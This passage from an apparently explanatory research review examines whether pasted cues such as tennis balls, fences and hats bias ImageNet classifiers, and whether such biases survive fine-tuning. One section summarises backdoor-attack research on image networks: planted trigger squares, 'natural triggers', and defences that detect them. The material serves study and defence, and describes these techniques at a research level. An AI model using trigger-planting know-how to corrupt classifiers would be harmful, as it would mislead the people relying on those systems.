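With 50,000 images, the random choice of photographs has little effect on the result. The standard error of a 30% share is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 50{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for 100 images. But this calculation only covers variation from the choice of photographs. If the researchers paste the same picture of a ball in the same place every time, the test can't show how much the result depends on that particular picture or its position.

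The photographs should also come from many classes, unlike the whales in the baseball test of 2019. A large shift guarantees this, because with 50 validation images per class, 15,000 predictions of "tennis ball" must involve photographs from at least 300 classes. A rise to 2%, or 1,000 predictions, could come from just 20 classes, and these might all show lawns or round yellow things. If the shift is small, the predictions therefore need to be broken down by original class before one can describe the cue as working "whatever the picture's main subject". Salman and colleagues give no percentages in their text, so readers can't do this calculation for their cues from the text alone.

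Position and size can also affect the result. In the baseball test, even the favoured class depended on the size of the ball. A thorough test would paste several pictures of the cue at many positions and sizes and report how much the shift varies. Raising the cue's opacity in small steps from 0 to 1 and noting when each prediction changes shows how strong the cue has to be for each picture, not just whether it works at full strength.

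Finally, the effect might be specific to one network. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up different. Salman and colleagues averaged over five trials in several of their experiments with the planted square, and also tried the square on other architectures. They describe no such repeats for the fence, hat and ball, and the ImageNet result for these comes from the ResNet-18.

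A later overlay test covered a much wider range of models. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) added a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation images. The watermark works as a cue for the class "carton" because many carton pictures in the training set have it. The paper tested models ranging from a ResNet-50 to large "foundation" models, which developers train on very broad data, and reported that all of them relied on the watermark. This is good evidence that a cue of this kind can still work when the model changes, but only indirect evidence about tennis balls, which a different network might handle differently.

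### Separating the cue from the act of pasting

A pasted ball hides part of the picture and leaves unnatural edges, and either can change a prediction even if the network has learned nothing about yellow balls.

The standard remedy is to repeat the whole test with a neutral patch, which has the same area and goes in the same place but doesn't resemble the cue. For a handwritten label on a mug, this would be a blank label. For a ball, it could be a plain grey disc. One then subtracts the shift that the neutral patch causes from the shift that the cue causes. In a linear classifier, this works perfectly. If $g_i$ are the pixel values of the neutral patch, the scores of the two edited images differ by

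$$\sum_i m_i w_{ki} c_i - \sum_i m_i w_{ki} g_i$$

The photograph $x$ cancels out, and so does the effect of hiding part of it, although in a deep network that effect cancels only roughly. The background gap of Xiao and colleagues uses the same idea.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that a grey disc raises "tennis ball" from 0.1% to 0.4% and changes 7,000 predictions overall. Then covering part of the image accounts for 0.3 of the 29.9 percentage points, and the remaining 29.6 come from what distinguishes the ball from the disc. Covering could also explain many of the 6,000 unexplained changes among other classes.

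No patch is truly neutral. Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. When half of the squares were black, the predictions of a ResNet-50 were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labeled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Lost information can't be the main reason, because the predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important squares first. The network was apparently classifying the black squares. When the researchers trained it on pictures with half of the squares missing, its predictions became much more stable.

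A grid of black squares over half a photograph looks quite like a crossword, and a single grey disc should disrupt the classification far less. Still, the network seems to assign pictures it can't recognise to certain classes, including "carton", the same class that the watermark makes more likely. The two effects may be unrelated, since a transparent watermark hides very little, but testing a meaningless watermark would help show whether the whole shift is specific to the real one. Trying several neutral patches, such as grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the covered area, is also safer than relying on any single one.

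Jain and colleagues also found a way to remove part of a picture without putting anything in its place. A vision transformer is a network that takes in an image as a set of small patches, and it can skip some of them. When they dropped patches, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and it kept its original answer for many pictures even with large parts missing. Dropping the patches that a pasted ball would cover would show the effect of losing that part of the photograph, without the effect of adding the ball. A ResNet can't skip patches because it needs a complete rectangle of pixels.

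Other controls help to find out which property of the cue matters:

| Control for the ball | What it holds fixed | What it would mean if "tennis ball" gained much less |
|---|---|---|
| Grey disc of the same size in the same place | Covered area and outline | The ball's colour or surface matters |
| Blue ball with the same seam and shading | Shape and surface | The colour matters |
| Yellow square of equal area | Colour and amount of covering | The round shape or the surface matters |
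| The same ball, placed so that it leaves the main object uncovered | The cue itself | Hiding the object, or the ball's position, contributed to the shift |

For the last of these, one can use ImageNet's bounding boxes to find a free spot. Many photographs don't have one because the object fills the frame. The rest show smaller objects, which a cue may override more easily, so a fair comparison requires repeating the original test on the same photographs.

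A fence pattern needs different controls because, when it stretches across the picture, it breaks up the outlines of everything behind it but leaves most of the object visible. A suitable comparison would be a different arrangement of lines, such as parallel stripes, with the same thickness, colour and number of pixels covered. If stripes also produced "chainlink fence", the network would be responding to thin lines in general. For the hat, the obvious comparison is another hat. If a baseball cap led to "cowboy hat", that would suggest a broad cue. The same result with a Stetson would be much less surprising.

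Salman and colleagues report no test of a neutral patch, such as a grey disc, for any of the three cues. In the closest comparison, which they made for their main question, they pasted the same cues onto the small images of CIFAR-10. Networks they had trained only on that dataset kept an almost uniform output distribution, so the overlays don't skew every network toward one class. But those networks had ten classes and a different training set, so we can't infer from them how a grey disc would affect the ImageNet network, whose classes include "maze" and "carton".

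The missing control doesn't matter very much for the direction of the shifts, because the three cues partly serve as controls for each other. If pasting alone caused the shifts, we would expect the same few classes to gain each time, as they did with the black squares. Instead, a different class gained with each cue, and it was the class the researchers had in mind when they picked that cue. Rough edges or a hidden dog are unlikely to explain this pattern.

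Even with exact percentages, one couldn't tell how much of each shift came from the added cue and how much came from covering the original object, which weakens the evidence for its class. The missing controls also make it uncertain what the cues are. "Circular yellow shape" is a reasonable guess about what the network responds to in a tennis ball, but the felt or the curved seam might matter more, and finding out would require a test with a plain yellow disc.

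## What remains of the cues after fine-tuning, 2022 to 2026

When people fine-tune an ImageNet network to tell birds or dishes apart, they replace its last layer, which removes the class "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues asked whether the ball still affects the adapted model's predictions. They use the term "bias transfer" for a bias of the source model that persists in the adapted model.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight alone

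A linear classifier with two classes is enough to see how this could happen. Let $y$ be 0 or 1, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turn the score $w^\top x$ into a probability for class 1. The gradient of the loss for one target image is then

$$\nabla \ell_w(x, y) = (\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\,x$$

The part in brackets is a single number, the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so the gradient is the image multiplied by that number. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from $w$, so the total change in $w$ is always a weighted sum of target images. Training therefore never changes the classifier's sensitivity to a direction at right angles to all of those images. Salman and colleagues give this logistic gradient, although their text mentions squared loss. Squared loss would also give a number times $x$, so the conclusion is the same.

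Such directions must exist if the target dataset has fewer images than there are numbers in each image. Each image has 150,528 numbers, so even the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can't cover every direction.

In a simple example, a source model has weights $w = (1, 3)$, and its second input measures how much round yellow stuff is in the picture. The target images contain none, so their second input is always 0. The first image is $x = (2, 0)$ with label 0, and the step size is 0.5. The score is 2, the probability is 0.88, and the gradient is $0.88 \times (2, 0) = (1.76, 0)$. The step changes $w$ to $(0.12, 3)$. A second image, $(-2, 0)$ with label 1, changes it to $(-0.44, 3)$. The first weight has switched sign to suit the new task, while the second is still 3. The adapted classifier now gives the image $(2, 0)$ a 29% probability of class 1. Adding one unit of yellow, which makes the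 image $(2, 1)$, raises that probability to 89%.

Even one target image with a little yellow in it, such as $(2, 0.1)$, would change the second weight. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would also lower it, but very slowly. With the settings from one of the paper's smaller fine-tuning runs, the second weight would start at 3 and end above 2.99.

Unlike in this example, fine-tuning a real network discards the old last layer, including its weights for "tennis ball". A feature in the earlier layers that responds to round yellow things can survive. Fixed-feature fine-tuning leaves those layers unchanged and trains a new last layer, which has a weight from the feature to each new class. If the feature is zero on every target image, these new weights get no gradient and keep their random starting values (apart from weight decay). If it responds faintly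 to yellowish frogs, say, the class "frog" may get a positive weight, and a pasted tennis ball could then activate the feature far more strongly than any frog did. In both cases, the ball can push predictions toward a class unrelated to tennis.

### The three cues on other datasets

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and none for fences, hats or balls. Salman and colleagues overlaid each cue on its test images and looked at the distribution of the networks' outputs. The outputs skewed heavily toward one class in networks adapted from ImageNet, under both fixed-feature and full-network fine-tuning, but not in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

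They repeated the test on six more datasets, though not with every cue, and report the same contrast each time.

| Target dataset | Subject | Classes | Training images | Cues overlaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | Fence, hat, ball |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals | 100 | 50,000 | Ball |
| Birdsnap | Birds | 500 | 32,677 | Fence, ball |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft | 100 | 6,667 | Ball |
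| Oxford 102 Flowers | Flowers | 102 | 2,040 | Fence |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 101 | 75,750 | Fence |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 397 | 19,850 | Fence, ball |

The researchers reason that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain the cues because it doesn't contain the classes. This doesn't quite follow, since a photograph labelled "horse" may well have a fence in it. But the networks trained from scratch on the same photographs showed no skew, and they could have learned to use fences too if fences had helped to predict CIFAR-10's labels.

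A more serious problem is that pretraining changes a network in many ways at once. A network with ImageNet features might skew toward one class whenever someone pastes a foreign object onto a small picture, whether or not the object looks like a fence. Testing a neutral patch would help rule this out, but the researchers report no such test here either. Comparing two source networks that differ only in the bias would be better still, and this is feasible if the researchers plant the bias themselves.

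### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs. The design comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a small pattern that later controls the network's answers. Attackers usually change the labels too, but the researchers left them alone, so the square became a cue for the 118 dog classes. They trained one source model on the altered ImageNet and another on the clean version, then fine-tuned both on target data without the square.

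They measured the bias by adding the square to test images and computing the attack success rate, the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong. With fixed-feature fine-tuning, the rate was higher for the network trained on the altered source data on every target dataset shown. With full-network fine-tuning, it was still higher, but by less. Since both networks were tested with the same square on the same pictures, the difference can't come from the square covering part of the image. The experiment is therefore better evidence for bias transfer in general than the fence and the ball are, although a plain, unchanging square is an unusually easy cue to learn.

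The weaker result for full-network fine-tuning may depend on the architecture. When the researchers tried other standard networks on CIFAR-10, the bias again transferred with fixed features, but with full-network fine-tuning every architecture except the ResNet-18 seemed more robust to the square. They also used the ResNet-18 to test the fence, hat and ball, so those cues might have less effect after full-network fine-tuning on another architecture.

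Adding the square to more of the dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it, but after fine-tuning, the attack success rate had no clear relationship to the square's frequency in the source data. The bias transferred even when the square appeared in only a small fraction of the source images.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to the target training images at random, equally often in every class. This worked when they fine-tuned the full network, but some of the bias remained when they kept the features fixed. Plausibly, this is because the frozen features mix the square with other things, such as yellow objects or sharp corners, so training the new last layer to discount the square would also make it discount useful evidence.

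Two further experiments replaced the square with things that occur in real photographs. In the first, the researchers selected source photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned the network on 485 cat and 485 dog photographs without people. After either kind of fine-tuning, a person in the picture still affected the network's choice between "dog" and "cat". A control network whose source data contained no people was also slightly sensitive to them, which the researchers attributed to other objects in the pictures.

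In the second experiment, networks learned to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. In the source data, 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on new faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. It was still more sensitive to gender than a network with a balanced source, even when they retrained all its layers, which had been enough to remove the reliance on the yellow square.

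### Changing the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They also used CelebA, where the labels cover attributes such as hair colour and earrings. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women so that its features would respond strongly to gender, and trained three control networks to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 faces, separately for each of 11 attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute to whom the network assigns it.

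The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the controls for seven of the 11 attributes, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. Bias transferred more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and when it was harder to learn than gender. The transferred bias tended to fade with more data. The choice of source model stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. In a subset of COCO where the objects were closely tied to gender, however, the difference between source models grew when the researchers went from 1,000 images to 10,000. They suspect that the network kept relying on the correlation because it was so useful there.

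To correct the bias, Wang and Russakovsky changed the mix of faces used for fine-tuning. In the eye bags task, women made up 20% of the test faces with eye bags. The researchers fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available network pretrained without labels, on sets in which this percentage varied. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random face with eye bags higher than a random face without them.

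| Women among the fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Going from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance. Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones brought a smaller improvement, from −0.45 to −0.34. With only 128 images, reducing the bias took a bigger change in the mix.

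Part of the −0.46 probably came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because at 20% the network learned from the fine-tuning faces to associate eye bags with men. The table therefore shows that the right target data can reduce the total bias, but not how much of that bias was inherited. The fence and the ball are different, because CIFAR-10 has no obvious correlation with them to adjust.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Salman's group froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow square result, where retraining all the layers on balanced data solved the problem, but not the result for old and young faces, where a bias remained after full-network fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images. The two groups also used different architectures, and Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate. These choices may have mattered, but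 neither group tested this.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that fine-tuned networks can inherit biases, and that target data which break the link between cue and class can reduce or remove them. Both remedies require knowing the cue. Wang and Russakovsky had a gender label for every face, and Salman and colleagues knew about the square because they had added it themselves. Someone who fine-tunes an ImageNet network on birds has no reason to add tennis balls to the training pictures unless they already know that tennis balls are a cue.

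### Retraining only the last layer

If the problem lies in how a network weighs its features, the features themselves might not need to change. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using the Waterbirds dataset. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

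The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the training set in the normal way. Its accuracy was 98.1% on average but 74.9% on the worst group. They then replaced the last layer with one trained on held-out images, using an equal number from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training faces were blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

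This worked because the network had learned what the birds look like but gave too much weight to the water. In an extreme version of the test, the background matched the bird in every training image. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the normal test pictures and about 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that retraining the last layer is "sufficient" seems to conflict with the yellow square result, where a new last layer couldn't fully neutralise the cue even on balanced data. But they had first fine-tuned all the layers on the bird photographs, so the features already suited the task. In the first version of their paper, they note that features taken directly from an ImageNet network gave poor results on both datasets. They also measure success by accuracy in the worst group, which can be high even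 if the model is still somewhat sensitive to the background.

Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network reweights the features it has already learned, without changing them. On ImageNet-9, retraining this layer on objects with random backgrounds made the network more accurate on such images and on objects in front of paintings. The method was less effective against the tendency to classify by texture rather than shape. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a whole network trained on those images.

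Later work suggests that last-layer retraining needs balanced data to help. Some earlier studies had reported gains from retraining the last layer on held-out images that were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training if the balance between groups stayed the same. The methods that had seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first network got wrong. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), who also looked at medical data, concluded that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

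Indirect balancing is useful to people who can't name the cue, but it still needs some target images that contradict it. The Waterbirds training set has 56 such images, which show waterbirds on land. If a set of aircraft photographs contains no tennis balls, there are no such images to give more weight to.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used other cues and tasks, and several have looked inside the network for the source of the bias. *SpurLens* (2025) used a modern version of fixed-feature fine-tuning, training linear classifiers for 15 ImageNet classes on features from the image-processing part of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The classifiers were more accurate on images with strong spurious cues than on images with weak ones, and the gap was about as large as the full model's. The image features thus appear to account for much of the bias,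 though the size of the effect varied a lot between classes. The new training data could also have contributed, because the cues still tend to accompany the objects in the ImageNet pictures used to train the classifiers.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced shortcuts through the layers of fine-tuned networks and found that their location depended on the dataset and the architecture, so no general rule determines which layers to freeze. Features learned from clean data made networks more robust, because they contained little besides the proper evidence for the final layers to use.

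In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) make the most direct recent claim that fine-tuning leaves a bias in place. They examined a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Attention heads determine which parts of an image the model draws on, and one of this model's 144 heads focused on the text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays, the head still focused on the text in 121 of those 123.

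That number describes where one attention head looks, not what the network predicts. In an already fine-tuned X-ray classifier, switching the head off changed 4.9% of the predictions for affected images and 5.2% for the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, though the head could also be unimportant for the diagnosis. They also report that the text helps to predict disease in the training data because it reveals which hospital took the image. Fine-tuning on that data would therefore not be expected to suppress the response to text, whereas a response to tennis balls doesn't help a network classify CIFAR-10 images.

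Pretraining can also protect against shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compared two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of dogs and cats that could be classified by either the animal or a shortcut. The network without pretraining relied on the shortcut, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animals. ImageNet has many dogs and some cats, so the pretrained network could already use the animals' features easily. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that networks depended slightly less on an object's position after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), pretrained models generally performed better across seven datasets, including for disadvantaged groups, but the gaps between groups didn't consistently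 shrink.

*From Global to Local* (2025) tested whether the bias of a source model predicts its bias after adaptation, using social biases in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It compared measures of bias before and after adaptation in 28 combinations, and strong correlations were hard to find. Similarly, the frequency of the yellow square in the source data didn't predict its effect after fine-tuning. To find out whether an adapted bird classifier reacts to fences, one would have to paste fences onto pictures of birds and run that classifier on them.

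## Whether the shift shows a bias or a correct detection

A photograph of a dog with a tennis ball pasted onto it contains a tennis ball, so a network that outputs "tennis ball" has correctly detected an object. It may have recognised the dog as well, but it can output only one class. On this view, the output shift that Salman and colleagues measured comes from a flaw in the test, which allows only one label per picture, and is not evidence of a flaw in the network.

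ImageNet's rules support the objection. The image of the dog with the pasted ball could have entered the dataset as "tennis ball" if it had turned up in a search for that term, because the workers who checked the labels ignored other objects.

The output format adds to the problem. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of both animals. Softmax gives each animal 0.5, so the output looks uncertain. The classifier might have given both animals 0.9 if it had calculated a separate probability for each.

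### How often ImageNet pictures have several right answers

Many ImageNet pictures have more than one valid label even when nothing has been pasted into them. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Workers narrowed down candidate labels taken from the top five predictions of ten models. Other workers then picked one label for each distinct object and chose the main object. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 images. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

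All the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested were roughly 10% less accurate on the multi-object images. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture. Many apparent errors on these images were therefore correct answers about a different object. The objection is that the same is true of the errors with the pasted ball.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the ImageNet validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They kept the original label wherever a group of models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to human labellers. About 29% of the relabelled images had several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym, such as "laptop" and "notebook". The researchers dropped 3,163 images that were left with no label, so the new set has 46,837 images, with 57,553 labels. Judged by the new labels, the original labels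 were right for 90.02% of the images and the best single network was right for 90.55%.

Estimates of how common such images are vary a lot. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and found several valid classes in 33.3% of them. They put the rate at 14.9% using Beyer and colleagues' labels and 21.6% using Tsipras and colleagues' labels. They attribute the difference to their more exhaustive labelling.

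The same audits are also evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which a network detects every object and names one at random. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that random naming would match that label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. These networks had apparently learned which of several objects is usually the labelled one.

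Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. In pictures of it, people tend to see the military uniform as the main object, but the models still predict "pickelhaube". The researchers suspect that the models exploit a pattern in the dataset, where uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but the helmet seldom appears in pictures labelled "military uniform".

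The tennis ball may work in the same way. If most ImageNet photographs of a dog with a ball carry the label "tennis ball", a network gets a higher test score by predicting that label for them. It would then have detected a real object and also learned a labeling pattern in the dataset, so the shift could show both a correct detection and a bias.

Random naming also gives a rough baseline for the pasting test. If each edited picture contained one original object and one ball, a network that recognised both and named one at random would answer "tennis ball" half the time. A share of 80% would therefore indicate a preference for the ball, but the 30% in the invented example from the 2022 test would not, even though it is 300 times the original share.

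### Three replies, and the cues they fit

One reply is that the cue may be broader than the object. This argument is strongest for the hat, because "cowboy hat" is the wrong label for most other kinds of hat.

The reply is weaker for the other two cues. Wire mesh laid over a whole picture looks much like a photograph taken through a fence. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, describes the yellow shape used as an ImageNet cue simply as a tennis ball.

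Another reply is that the cue displaces a larger main subject. A person who sees a large dog and a small ball would normally answer "dog". This reply applies to the ball and the hat if they were small, but not to a fence that stretches across the frame, because such a fence is as prominent as anything behind it.

ImageNet labels do not necessarily name the main subject of an image. Volkov and colleagues cut the labelled objects out of each validation image and classified them separately. In about 10% of cases, models failed on the largest object but succeeded on a smaller one. A network that names a small object in a natural photograph can be right by ImageNet's rules, so naming it instead of the main subject is a fault only if the user wants the main subject.

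The remaining reply concerns tasks that have no class for the cue. All three cues skewed the answers of fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10, which has no "tennis ball" class, so the skewed answers can't be correct detections. This is a good reason to worry about reusing the network, but it doesn't show that the original classifier was wrong. A feature that detects tennis balls perfectly could still cause errors in a task that has no class for them.

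The objection has no force against co-occurring cues that work without the class object, such as the empty bird feeder that produces "hummingbird".

### The ball as a natural trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues discuss the tennis ball as part of research on backdoor attacks, which is also the source of the yellow square experiment. Many defences treat training images that contain the planted pattern, which they call the trigger, as outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody has formally described what natural image datasets look like. They argue that, without further assumptions, a defender can't tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

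To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, which gave fairly plausible pictures of cats with hats. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network toward "cat". Their second example, the tennis ball, requires no change to the training set, because adding a ball to a picture already pushes an ordinary ImageNet network toward "tennis ball". This makes the ball a natural trigger, meaning a pattern that acts like a planted trigger in an untampered network. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss a dog can use it whether or not "tennis ball" is a true answer.

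To compare planted and natural patterns, Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function $\phi$ that assigns 1 or 0 to an image. For example, $\phi$ could be 1 if the image contains cat ears and 0 otherwise. Such a feature differs from the numerical features inside a network. Its support, $\Phi(S)$, is the set of training images in $S$ for which $\phi$ is 1.

The output function measures how well networks handle images with the feature after training on a given number of them. One trains many networks on random subsets $S'$ of the training set, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$. For an image $z$ that is not in the subset, $f(z; S')$ is the network's margin, roughly how far the labelled class scores above its closest rival. The output function averages this margin over images with the feature and over subsets that contain exactly $k$ such images:

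$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \mathcal{D}_S}\big[f(z;S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

The strength of the feature is the gain from one more training image that has it:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a dataset has four pictures of tennis balls. Holding one out for testing leaves at most three for training. Suppose also that networks trained with exactly one ball picture give the four pictures average margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 when each is held out. Then $g(1)$ is the mean of these margins, 0.5. The table compares the ball with grass, which appears in pictures of many classes and barely helps identify any of them.

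| Training images with the feature, $k$ | Ball: $g(k)$ | Ball: strength | Grass: $g(k)$ | Grass: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | | 1.2 | |

When training includes no ball pictures, the networks misclassify the held-out ones, giving a negative margin. The first ball picture adds 2.5 to the margin and the third adds only 0.3. Grass has little effect at any point.

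Khaddaj and colleagues added a red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose with the number of such images in training, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

Their defence assumes that a planted trigger is the strongest feature among those that appear in equally many training images. In one test, adding the trigger to the test images cut accuracy from 86.64% to 19.90%. The researchers then removed the 10% of training images that scored as most suspicious under their method and trained a new network, which was 85.06% accurate on images with the trigger.

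Strength measures the effect of one more training image, whereas the output shift measures the effect of adding the cue to test images. In one test with 5% of the training images altered, the trigger worked very well, but its strength was essentially zero for networks trained on half of the data because more examples no longer made a difference. Every ImageNet class has at least 732 training images, so the ball's strength could also have fallen to near zero. Khaddaj and colleagues ran all their detection tests on CIFAR-10, so they did not measure the ball's strength.

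The definition also doesn't determine whether the ball is a bias. "Contains a tennis ball" and "contains a yellow disc" are both features, and either could be strong. Preferring one over the other requires a view of what the label should mean.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) separates natural from planted triggers by assuming that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes. The method finds the smallest set of hidden features whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, also swap the predictions. It then does the same for pictures with and without the trigger, and counts the trigger as natural if the two sets have much in common. Adding this check to an existing scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but raised the number of planted triggers it missed by up to 30%.

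Liu and colleagues describe a 25-by-25-pixel patch, resembling the eyes and beak of a junco (a small songbird), that made an untampered ImageNet network misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. They think such triggers are inevitable between similar classes. When a trigger works between classes that look different to people, they suspect that the dataset contains too much of the feature.

A tennis ball would presumably count as natural under this method, since it distinguishes the class. But "natural" means only that nobody planted the trigger. Liu and colleagues would also count replacing 80% of a picture with one from another class as a natural trigger, and hardly anyone would call the changed answer a bias.

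### Observations that would separate the readings

Salman and colleagues report which class ranked first after pasting. The original class's rank would also be informative. If the network ranks "tennis ball" first and "dog" second for a picture of a dog, it still recognises the dog, and much of the shift comes from counting only the top answer. If "dog" falls to fiftieth place, the ball has disrupted recognition of the rest of the picture, unless a neutral patch in the same place has the same effect.

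Second-ranked predictions carry information even in networks trained with single labels. Beyer and colleagues found that second and third predictions were much less accurate than first ones, but far better than chance. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, placed between two and nine cut-out objects on a black canvas and checked whether a model's top predictions, one per object, matched them. The 315 models they tested could recognise several objects at once, though some were much better at it than others. One model that ranked 56th in standard ImageNet accuracy came third on this test. The objects on each canvas were of similar size, so the results don't show what models predict when a large dog is next to a small ball.

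"Dog" staying in second place wouldn't completely rule out a bias. If a yellow disc adds 2 to the "tennis ball" score and leaves all other scores unchanged, "dog" also stays second, even though there is no tennis ball in the picture.

Scoring each class independently as yes or no would test more directly how much allowing only one answer contributes to the shift. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each class score into its own probability. Scores of 5 for "tennis ball" and 4 for "dog" become 99% and 98%, so both classes get a yes. If pasting in a ball adds a yes for "tennis ball" and rarely removes the yes for the original subject, the objection holds for most of the shift.

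This requires a newly trained network, because subtracting 6 from every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the sigmoid values in the example to 27% and 12%, which changes both answers to no. Beyer and colleagues trained networks with sigmoid scores, and the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 76.0% to 76.3% in their shortest runs, but they didn't test pasted cues. Their training images also had only one label each, so a picture of a dog and a ball labelled "tennis ball" would have trained the network to answer no for "dog". A fair test needs training labels that list both the dog and the ball.

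Comparing the ball with the plain yellow disc would show whether the network recognises a tennis ball or merely something round and yellow, which neither of these tests can show. If the ball raises "tennis ball" by 30 percentage points and the disc by 2, the network needs details specific to tennis balls, and correct detection is the better description. If the disc raises it by 28 points, most of the effect occurs without a tennis ball, which is a shortcut bias.

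People should judge the disc too, since a realistic one might pass for a ball. When Tsipras and colleagues asked workers about one label at a time, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one for nearly 40% of the images. The workers accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between them. People judging the disc should therefore choose from a list that includes "lemon", "balloon" and "none of these", rather than answer whether the picture contains a tennis ball.

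## The search for harmful cues across all ImageNet classes, 2021 to 2023

Pasting a cue onto pictures can only test a cue that someone already suspects. To find cues that nobody had thought of, researchers picked out the network's hidden features that contribute most to each class and asked people what those features respond to.

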